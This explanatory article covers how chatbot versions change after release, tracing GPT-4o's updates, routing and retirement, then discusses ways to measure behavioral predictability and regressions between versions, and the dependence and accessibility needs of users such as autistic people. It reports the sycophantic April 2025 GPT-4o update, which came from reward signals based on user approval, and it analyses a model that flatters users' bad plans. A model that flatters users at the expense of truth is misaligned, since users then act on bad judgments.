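# Model improvement and behavioral predictability for users who depend on a chatbot

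## How chatbots change after release, and the case of GPT-4o

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT keep changing after people have started to use them. Developers correct errors, adjust the chatbot's tone, and train it to flatter less. They intend these changes as improvements, and many are. But some people have arranged part of their work, their communication or their way of coping around how one particular version responds, and a change that helps most users may take away something these people rely on.

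GPT-4o is a well-documented example. OpenAI launched it in 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although some users wanted to keep it. A company can change many things about a chatbot while the name on the screen stays the same, so it helps to know what a model version is.

### What a model version is, and how it changes

A chatbot runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn the text of a conversation into a reply. Training sets the weights, and a model version is one particular set of them, fixed at the end of a round of training. The app combines that version with other components, including hidden written instructions, a memory of earlier chats, and software that decides which model handles each message.

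Retraining changes the weights themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first trains a base model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The balance between the signals shapes the model's final behavior, so a developer who adds one signal can unintentionally weaken the effect of another.

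A developer cannot always tell users what has changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-4o on August 12, 2024 because users tended to prefer the new version in tests. OpenAI said that it would have liked to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

A developer can also change a chatbot's behavior without changing its weights. One way is to rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In January 2026 OpenAI did this to make the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. Another way, for models that work through a problem before they answer, is to change how long they take. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened this time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking on purpose and for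 a third, "Extended", by accident. Until OpenAI restored the third on February 4, more than three weeks later, users who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than they had selected.

Routing can change a chatbot's behavior without altering any model. Software reads the conversation and picks a model for each message, so two replies in one chat may come from different models.

The default is the model a person gets without choosing one. When a company changes the default, users who never open the model menu get the new model. If the old version stays on the menu, users have legacy access to it until the provider retires it, which means permanently withdrawing it from the product. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, it automatically continued existing chats on the successor models, so a person who reopened an old conversation could get the next reply from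 a different model.

### Why a dated version can stay fixed while the app changes

Software developers can use OpenAI's models outside the ChatGPT app through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the models. The API offers dated versions, called snapshots, which OpenAI says let a developer "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behavior remains consistent. For example, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to the same November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o regardless of later changes to GPT-4o in the app.

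In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted what appears to be older OpenAI documentation on why developers can pin a model snapshot. According to the passage, a new version may do better on most measures but worse on some tasks. A business whose product depends on one of those tasks can keep using its current version until it has tested the replacement.

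ChatGPT users have had no equivalent. OpenAI can change the app's model, system prompt and routing for everyone at once. Even in the API, the models behind some names change when the app's do. For example, chat-latest points to the model ChatGPT currently offers its paying users, and OpenAI updated it on October 7, 2026, the day it began the general rollout of GPT-6 in the app's Chat tab.

A snapshot also protects users less than it might seem to. It preserves the model without the instructions and memory that ChatGPT adds, and it may not be the version a person knew. In March 2025 OpenAI made the GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT available to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest, a name whose underlying model could change, and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that OpenAI had not released a dated version of this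 later GPT-4o, and that it removed chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026. Someone who relied on GPT-4o as it behaved in mid-2025 could therefore go back only to the November 2024 snapshot. In October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, including that one, would shut down on January 14, 2027.

### Alignment and sycophancy

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend and in ways that are good for them. OpenAI sets out the behavior it intends in a public document, the Model Spec, and has described the larger aim as "aligning model values with people's welfare". What a user asks for, what the developer intends and what is good for the user are usually compatible, but much of the difficulty of alignment lies in the cases where they conflict.

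Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, is one of those cases. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a model rewarded in training for human approval can come to produce answers that look better to the person judging them without being better.

In May 2025 OpenAI described a model as sycophantic if it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. Three months later, its *ChatGPT release notes* defined sycophancy more narrowly, as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", and distinguished it from warmth, such as saying "Good question" or briefly recognizing the user's circumstances. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in training. OpenAI called making a model warm without making it sycophantic an ongoing research challenge. Training a model against flattery may therefore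 also remove some warmth, which users who valued it will notice.

### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) presented it as the company's new flagship, a single model that could take in text, sound, images and video. By Wu's count, it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original ChatGPT.

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Some of the changes were small and easy to see. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had become more enthusiastic in its use of emoji, and in March, early testers found that it used fewer. Users therefore never had one fixed model to rely on, and a person who used GPT-4o every day for a year had already used several versions.

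OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The release note for April 25 mentioned "subtle changes" to the way the model responded, which would make it more proactive, but the new version was markedly sycophantic. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had changed the model's weights as well as its system prompt. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt again to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, so the release notes date the reversal to April 29.

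OpenAI later traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the app. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

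The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. Average approval had failed to reveal a change for the worse, and it could just as easily miss a loss that falls on a small group while everyone else is pleased. OpenAI concluded that no launch is small and that it should announce even subtle changes. It also decided to give hands-on testing more weight, because so many people now depended on its models in their daily lives.

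OpenAI made the next disruptive change deliberately. On August 7, 2025, it began rolling out GPT-5 as the new default for everyone with an account, and described it as a simplification, with one system that would switch automatically between fast and slow ways of answering. OpenAI did not mention in its entry for that day that it was removing the older models. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that they disappeared from a consumer account as soon as GPT-5 reached it, with no notice period.

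OpenAI began to reverse the removal within a day. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage in deciding how long to keep older models (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). By August 12 GPT-4o was back in the model menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. Users on the free plan did not get it back, so for them the August 2025 removal was permanent. On August 15 OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, because users had found it too reserved and professional. According to the company's internal tests, this did not increase sycophancy.

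Users who selected GPT-4o were no longer guaranteed an answer from it. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI gave the example of a person showing signs of acute distress, and said it was making the change because reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. In late September, after GPT-4o users had noticed odd replies, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing such a system. In his statement, which Willison (2025) preserved, he said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

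Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", and the news site The Decoder observed that this category went well beyond acute distress. The safety case for routing is that a person in crisis may need a more careful answer than their preferred model would give. But routing also switched models in the conversations where someone who used GPT-4o for comfort would most have wanted the model they knew, and they would learn of the switch only by asking or by noticing the difference. On October 3, OpenAI began sending these messages to a newly updated GPT-5 Instant instead.

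On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought GPT-4o back earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. According to the company, their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and controls for qualities like warmth and enthusiasm. Given those improvements, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models that most people used. It acknowledged that the removals would frustrate some users.

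The 0.1% figure is stronger evidence that few people still chose GPT-4o than that few would miss it. OpenAI did not state what group the percentage referred to. If it meant all ChatGPT users, it included people on the free plan, who had not had the option since August. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and 0.1% of that would be about 700,000 people. Fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day, so the true figure may be well below this, but it was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The percentage also doesn't show how many of these people had only a mild preference for the model and how many would struggle without it.

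OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 641 days after its launch and fifteen days after announcing the date. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on business and education plans could keep using it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT they had built for particular tasks. Individual subscribers had to move to a newer model. Those who settled on GPT-5.1, one of two models OpenAI had recommended for their improved personality, had to move again on March 11, when OpenAI retired it less than four months after its release.

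## What behavioral predictability is and how to measure it

Behavioral predictability is how well a user can foresee, from past experience, what a model will do and how it will say it. Someone who has talked to one version of a chatbot every day for months usually has a fair idea of how it will answer. They may know, for example, that it opens with a kind word, keeps its paragraphs short and often gets dates wrong. When the provider retires that version, some of what they know no longer applies to the chatbot.

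### Predictability depends on the user as well as the model

A model that is predictable to someone who has used it for a year can be unpredictable to a new user. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a theoretical paper, formalizes this by defining a system's unpredictability as the error of the best available predictor, which depends on which predictors are available and how much information they have. The paper is mainly about predicting whether a system's output will be good, but a user who relies on a chatbot's manner also wants to predict the tone, length and pacing of its replies.

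People can misjudge how well they predict a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels. In one experiment, 200 people saw how a simple program had labeled 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then guessed how it would label new ones. For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the program's scoring. These participants guessed less accurately than the others but felt just as able to predict the program. If chatbot users make the same mistake, asking them whether a model feels predictable cannot replace testing whether they can predict it.

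Predictability is different from accuracy. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars that all perform equally well on average. One tends to fail on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can learn when not to use them. A passenger could not easily find a pattern in the failures of two others.

Behavioral predictability also differs from reliability as engineers use the word. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the task, predictability and safety. It defines predictability as how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, which researchers can measure without any user. Consistency helps users predict a model, but it doesn't measure quality. The paper's score for consistent outcomes is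 (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails a task gets the same full score as one that always succeeds. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the paper found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

A chatbot can be predictable without using the same wording each time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), raters judged whether two messages seemed "written by the same person in the same mood". Their instructions were to give a high score if the style matched, even if the content differed. A regular user probably expects a consistent style from a chatbot more than repeated sentences.

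### Variance within a version and shift between versions

A chatbot can surprise a regular user for two reasons. The first is within-version variance, or how much one version's responses differ when the same situation recurs. Some of this variance comes from deliberate randomness in how a model produces text, and some remains even when developers turn that randomness off. The second is between-version shift, or how much behavior changes when one version replaces another.

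A small calculation shows how they combine. Suppose a user often tells a chatbot about a bad day at work, and what matters to them is whether it offers comfort before advice. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If the user expects comfort first with probability f, and the version actually does this with probability q, their average score is

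q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the within-version variance, which remains however much experience the user has. The term (f − q)² is the squared gap between what the user expects and what the version does, and it shrinks as the user learns.

Suppose the old version offers comfort first 80% of the time and the user knows it. Their score is 0.16. The new version does so only 5% of the time. Its variance is just 0.0475, but the user still expects 80%, so their score rises to 0.0475 + 0.5625 = 0.61. The update has lowered the variance by more than two-thirds but made the user's forecasts almost four times worse. Once they have learned the new pattern, their score will fall to 0.0475 and they will predict this version better than they ever predicted the old one, though they may still dislike how it behaves.

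Real updates can have this effect. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave pairs of model versions 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, and compared their scores using a test that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed. The test divides the change in a score by the size of the change that measurement error would typically produce. Qwen 3, a small open model from Alibaba, was more consistent than Qwen 2.5. The estimated measurement error in each question's success rate fell from 0.045 to 0.031. Yet on 28% of the questions, the success rate changed by more than measurement error would likely explain. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) likewise found that a newer GPT model recognized crises more consistently than GPT-4o, and better on average.

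Anthropic's Claude Haiku models changed how they handled doctests, which are short examples inside a program that also serve as tests, with almost no variance within each version. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Haiku 3 kept all of the doctests, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. After a little practice, a programmer could have predicted each version's behavior perfectly, but those predictions would have been wrong after each update.

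To judge the size of a shift between versions, researchers need to know how much a single version varies. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they repeated a question. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. A version's manner can also be stable. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured the personality traits of several models five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation.

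Users can make this distinction only if they know that the version has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day. On six days, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 usually gave a different knowledge cutoff date, and its comments were about 16% longer and its ratings of proposed reforms lower. The researchers suspect that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name. Users could have found out only by asking the model about itself. Otherwise the change would have looked like ordinary variation, and they might have concluded that the model was erratic.

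### Counting what an update breaks

One measure of between-version shift comes from work on AI systems that advise people. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may keep trusting it on those patients.

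Bansal and colleagues measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, or P(new right | old right).

The negative flip rate comes from research on image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and divides the number of negative flips by the number of all cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases that the old version got right, so its rate equals 1 minus the compatibility. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

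Suppose an old version gets 80 of 100 tasks right. The new version gets 88 right, because it fixes 13 old errors and makes 5 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Compatibility is 75/80, or 93.75%. The negative flip rate is 5% of all tasks, or 6.25% by Sheng and Lu's definition. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure that divides the number of negative flips by the new version's total errors. Here that is 5/12, so about 42% of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make.

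A user who has learned exactly which 20 tasks the old version fails, and checks only those, misses no errors before the update. Afterwards, the user checks the same 20 tasks and catches the 7 errors that remain there, but needlessly checks 13 answers that are now correct and misses all 5 new errors. The update harms this user, even though it helps a user who never checks anything, whose missed errors fall from 20 to 12.

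Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with a game. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better with the update than without it when it added no new errors, but worse when it did, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI.

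The same payoffs put a price on the 100-task example:

| User | Errors missed, old version | Errors missed, new version | Earnings, old version | Earnings, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 20 | 12 | $0.00 | $1.60 |
| Checks the old version's 20 failures | 0 | 5 | $3.20 | $2.20 |
| Checks exactly the failures of the version in use | 0 | 0 | $3.20 | $3.52 |

The fall from $3.20 to $2.20 is a transition cost that lasts until the user has learned the new version's failures. After that, they are better off than before. The user may never benefit if the provider updates the model again before they have learned those failures.

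No real user knows a chatbot's failures as exactly as in the example. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of people using an answer they had seen to guess whether a model would succeed on another question. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models did not always perform as they guessed. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. People still act on these rough expectations, and an update can make them wrong.

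### Regressions between versions of language models

Negative flips are common when developers update language models. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found them within several model families, and more of them when the new version was only slightly better overall. A modest upgrade can therefore disrupt users more than its gain in accuracy would suggest.

Sheng and Lu studied six updates of small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points but still turned some correct answers into wrong ones, known as negative flips. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions, negative flips occurred largely where the old model had been unsure, but this link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. New errors can therefore appear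 in tasks that the old version handled with confidence, where an experienced user has least reason to look for them.

The effect of an update can also depend on how a person has learned to use the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama judged a passage's relevance to a search query, keeping the instructions fixed across versions. On one set of queries, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human judges from 55.8% to 35.6% under a simple prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under a more structured one. Even when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved on version 3.1 overall, it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. Chance variation was much smaller, with each Gemini Flash version's agreement score varying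 by less than 0.1 percentage points across three runs.

A small average gain can hide much larger changes in both directions. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 in Cacioli's test, but this combined 306 questions on which it did reliably better with 254 on which it did reliably worse. It improved in economics, physics and psychology and got worse in law. Llama 3.1 improved in law and got worse in physics, so the Llama update would have helped a law student and the Qwen update a physics student. Some of the movement occurs because a model's score on a question it nearly always gets right can hardly change except downward. But that would not explain why the two model families got worse in different subjects.

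Cacioli's results also show a weakness in the usual way of counting flips, which is to ask each version each question once. For the Llama update, this method missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Asking each question several times takes more computation but separates real differences between versions from random variation within each version. All the models in this test were small, so the exact percentages may not hold for the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

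### Why these measures miss tone, pacing and warmth

Compatibility and the negative flip rate can be measured only when there is a right answer. When a user says that they slept badly and dread the day ahead, many replies are acceptable. One version of the chatbot may respond with two gentle sentences and the next with a list of seven sleep tips. If both replies are factually correct, compatibility is perfect, even though the user no longer gets the kind of reply they came for.

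Scoring answers for quality instead of marking them right or wrong does not solve the problem. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of conversations by their overlap with a reference text and found many negative flips, because even small changes affect such a score. Someone must still decide how large a change must be to matter, and the answer will differ between users.

Comparing two replies side by side is more promising. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) uses an AI judge to pick which of two responses shows more of a trait, such as friendliness or formality. It then multiplies how often the responses differ in that trait by how consistently the same model shows more of it, corrected for chance. Suppose the judge compares an old and a new version on 100 prompts, sees no difference in formality on 20, and finds the new version more formal on 70 of the other 80.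 The new version is then more formal in 87.5% of the pairs that differ, against 50% expected by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is (0.875 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Multiplying this by the 80% of prompts that showed a difference gives a strength of 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Some developers already track tone from version to version. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that, over successive versions of a chatbot in public use, the share of preachy responses fell from about 25% to under 18%, while the share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The paper counts both changes as improvements, and for most users they probably were. But a user who valued the chatbot's neutral tone would have found the rise in positive sentiment a loss, and an average doesn't show how many such users there were.

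A measure of predictability for these users would have to start from the situations in which they rely on the model. Testers would run each version several times on those situations to separate changes between versions from ordinary variation between runs. They would compare whole conversations as well as single replies, because pacing, such as how long a model lets the user talk before giving advice, is visible only over several turns. They would also need to test users' expectations, for example by showing regular users unlabeled replies from both versions and asking which one they would have expected. If users can reliably pick out the old version, the change is large enough for them to notice, but this test doesn't show whether it harms them.

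### A predictably flattering model

A model that praises every plan a user shows it is highly predictable by the definition used here, because the user can always foresee its reply. This may seem to count against the definition, since such a model is not a good adviser.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts the same consequence. By its formula, a system that always produces the worst possible output has zero unpredictability, so the paper recommends pursuing predictability and good results together. It is clearer to say that a person who lost a flattering model they knew well lost a predictable model that was serving them badly. If a model counted as predictable only when its behavior was also good for the user, this person would by definition have lost no predictability, and we would have no term for the disruption they felt. Predictability is often valuable, and some disabled people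 need it to use a tool at all, but it does not by itself justify a model's behavior.

A user can also predict a reply without learning anything from it. Suppose 60 of a user's 100 plans are good and 40 are bad, and the model calls all of them good. The user can predict the praise, but it does not help them tell the good plans from the bad ones. Unless they realize this and discount the praise, they will act on the 40 bad plans. Even if they do discount it, the model is useless to them as a judge of plans, though they may still find it comforting.

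If the developer then trains the flattery away, the new version approves the 60 good plans and criticizes the 40 bad ones. Every verdict that was right before is still right, so compatibility is 100% and the negative flip rate is zero, the best possible score on both measures. But the model's verdict has reversed on 40 of the 100 plans, and a user who had come to count on its approval would mainly notice those reversals.

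## Dependence, and when a stable pattern is an access need

How much a user loses when a familiar chatbot changes depends on what they used it for. Someone who enjoyed its jokes will probably adjust to the new version within a few weeks, but someone who could answer their email only with its help may fall behind at work. Both might post the same angry comment on the day the provider retires the model, so the provider can't tell from complaints alone which users have lost help they needed.

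### Four ways of relying on a chatbot

Many users have only a preference or a habit. They like how one version writes, or they open the same app every morning without much thought, but they could give it up without much difficulty.

In functional reliance, the chatbot does something the person cannot easily do alone. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an autistic user who was too overwhelmed to start on anything, so they typed everything they had to do into ChatGPT and asked it to help them prioritize.

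In regulatory reliance, the regularity of the exchange steadies a person's mood or routine. Someone may go over the day's worries with a chatbot every night, get the same kind of calm questions each time, and sleep better for it. The content of any one reply may matter less to them than having the conversation go much as it did the night before.

In relational attachment, a person treats the chatbot as a friend or partner. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this with a scale of emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

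One person can have several of these ties at once. A dependent user is someone whose functioning or coping would worsen if the interaction pattern were lost and not replaced. A preference alone therefore doesn't make someone dependent, and attachment may or may not. A person who grieves for a lost model but keeps working, sleeping and seeing friends has been hurt by the transition but did not depend on the model. If the chatbot was their only way of calming down and they can no longer do so, they did depend on it.

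### Testing whether a person depends on the pattern

Someone who cannot manage without a chatbot may not need the behavior of one particular version, since any capable model might do. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how the person gets on with the old version, the new version and no chatbot, and keep measuring after the first difficult week to see whether they adjust.

Suppose two people each plan ten tasks a week and have trouble starting them. The new version of their chatbot is as capable as the old one but has a different manner.

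| Tasks started per week | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | 3 |
| Old version | 8 | 8 |
| New version, first week | 4 | 4 |
| New version, after a month | 7 | 4 |

The old version helped users A and B each start five more tasks. In the first week after the change, they look the same. After a month, A has recovered most of the benefit, so A needed a capable chatbot and some time to relearn. B has lost four of the five extra tasks and is not getting them back, which suggests that B depended on the old pattern.

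The researcher could then ask the new version to imitate the old one's manner, one feature at a time. If B starts eight tasks again once the replies are short and contain a single next step, B needed that format, which a provider can preserve much more easily than a whole retired model. It would also help not to tell B which version is running, because news of a retirement can upset people by itself.

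These tests are risky because taking away a support to see whether someone needs it may cause the harm being tested for. Researchers could limit the risk by letting participants switch back at any time, or by following users through changes that providers are already making.

### Dependence and compulsive use

Dependence is not harmful in itself. Many people depend on glasses or a hearing aid and are better off for it. Compulsive use is different because the person continues despite wanting to stop or despite the damage to their life. Fang and colleagues therefore measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences, separately from emotional dependence.

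A person can use a chatbot compulsively without being a dependent user. Someone who talks to one until three every morning may miss it badly at first but sleep and work better without it. Another person may use one for only ten minutes a day, to prepare for phone calls, and depend on it. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of dependence. Fang and colleagues cite research on online gaming in which intensely involved players had better outcomes than lonely people who played more casually.

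Dependence and access needs are hard to separate in some people. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of companion-chatbot users whom earlier researchers called "satisfied dependents". They reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use. The chatbot may have eased their loneliness while causing trouble elsewhere in their lives. Or the questionnaire may have partly measured how much they needed the chatbot, a need that a disabled person who uses one to get through the working day would also report.

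### What accessibility standards require

Accessibility rules already treat predictability as something some people need. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, includes an instruction to "make web pages appear and operate in predictable ways" in its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG).

W3C's *Understanding Guideline 3.2 Predictable* explains why some users need a predictable layout. A screen reader reads a page aloud as a single stream of speech, so its user cannot glance around to see how the parts fit together. A person who uses a screen magnifier sees only part of the page at a time and finds the menu more easily if it is always in the same place. People with cognitive limitations may become confused when components change position from one page to the next.

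The specific requirements are narrow. Moving the keyboard focus to a button must not by itself trigger a "change of context", and changing a setting may do so only if the site has warned the user. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a draft of the standard published in October 2023, defines changes of context as major changes that can disorient people who cannot see the whole page at once, such as opening a new window. Menus that appear on several pages must keep the same order, components with the same function must have consistent labels, and help must stay in a consistent place.

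A stricter requirement allows such changes only when the user asks for them or can turn them off. It belongs to AAA, the highest of three levels. W3C advises against requiring AAA across entire sites because some content cannot meet all AAA requirements.

These rules cover consistency between the pages of a site, not between its versions over time, so a company can redesign everything overnight and still comply.

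W3C's supplementary advice on cognitive disabilities covers change over time, but a site can meet WCAG without following it. W3C's *Support a Personalized and Familiar Interface* recommends letting people roll back to an earlier interface they know how to use. It gives the example of people who communicate with picture symbols. They usually learn only one set, and may not understand the symbols in another app.

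W3C's *Let Users Control When the Content Moves or Changes* describes a driver with a poor sense of direction who studies a route in advance and uses the GPS only for cues. When the GPS reroutes them around a small delay, they get lost. The page recommends that the GPS ask first, or let the driver return to the original route with one touch. It also says that unexpected changes can cause anxiety and confusion in people with cognitive and learning disabilities.

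According to W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021), meeting an access need can determine whether a disabled person can use a site at all, while other people can usually manage if it is not met. By that standard, a wish for familiarity becomes an access need when a disabled person cannot use the chatbot, or cannot do the task they use it for, without a stable pattern.

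The September draft of WCAG 3 (W3C, 2026) similarly distinguishes a barrier, which can prevent a disabled person from proceeding, from friction, which can hinder them. It adds that enough friction can become a barrier. If a new version of a chatbot answers every question with a wide table, it may only annoy a sighted reader but make the answers unusable for someone who has to listen to the table cell by cell.

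The draft covers apps as well as web pages and includes a guideline that algorithms should not disadvantage or harm users. So far, the provisions under that guideline are assertions, which are statements an organization makes about its own practices, and conformance does not depend on them. W3C expects the draft to need several more years of work.

### Where rules for interfaces fit conversation

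Much of this advice, such as warning people before a change, asking them first and offering a way back, applies to chatbots as well as to menus. When OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to a different model in September 2025, GPT-4o users were in much the same position as the driver with the GPS, because the system had a reason for the change but made it without asking them.

The format of a reply can work as an interface. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed a blind person who begins each new session by saying that they use a screen reader and want no stray punctuation such as asterisks. Another participant, who uses an eye tracker, has told their assistant to put commands in boxes so they can copy and paste them. If an update changed how the model formats text, these users could lose access.

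The rule that a component should behave the same way every time fits a chatbot less well than a search button, which has one job. A chatbot is useful because it responds to what the person says. Someone who describes the same bad day on ten evenings may need a different reply on the eleventh, when they mention they have stopped eating.

A menu also contains no claims about the world, so keeping it in the same place does the user no harm, whereas keeping a chatbot's answers the same may preserve an error or a flattering judgment. W3C allows an exception for changes that are essential to an activity, such as a game. A similar rule for chatbots would need an exception for correcting false or dangerous answers. It could still protect the length, order, format and tone of replies, where the accessibility case is strongest.

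### Scaffolding and mirroring among autistic users

Ma and colleagues studied what autistic people write in public about ChatGPT. They collected 6,013 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, dated January 2023 to September 2025, that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used GPT-4o mini to filter out irrelevant posts, leaving 3,984, and two researchers coded a sample of 162 to check the filter. While sorting the remaining posts into themes, the lead author removed more, such as those by people describing an autistic husband, so there are fewer than 3,984 first-person accounts.

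The researchers used 239 codes (short descriptive labels) for benefits and 50 for risks. Of the benefit codes, 86 concerned translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating, and 58 concerned starting and organizing tasks. These figures reflect the variety of what people wrote about, so they don't measure how many people benefited or came to harm.

Ma and colleagues describe ChatGPT as cognitive scaffolding, a support that takes over part of a mental task. One user typed in rambling thoughts and got back something that made sense. Another had ChatGPT turn an angry draft to a colleague into a calm request.

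Others used ChatGPT to steady themselves. One person, overwhelmed at a public pool, typed a few words asking for help and got it. Users liked that they could repeat questions and reply bluntly without trying anyone's patience or causing offense, so they did not have to mask (suppress autistic traits to fit in). Ma and colleagues contrast this with the unpredictable downsides of turning to other people.

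Some users also recognized their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's literal, logical replies, an effect the researchers call mirroring. One user called ChatGPT "the first place that thinks in a way we do". Another first learned from it that they were autistic, and received a professional diagnosis a year later.

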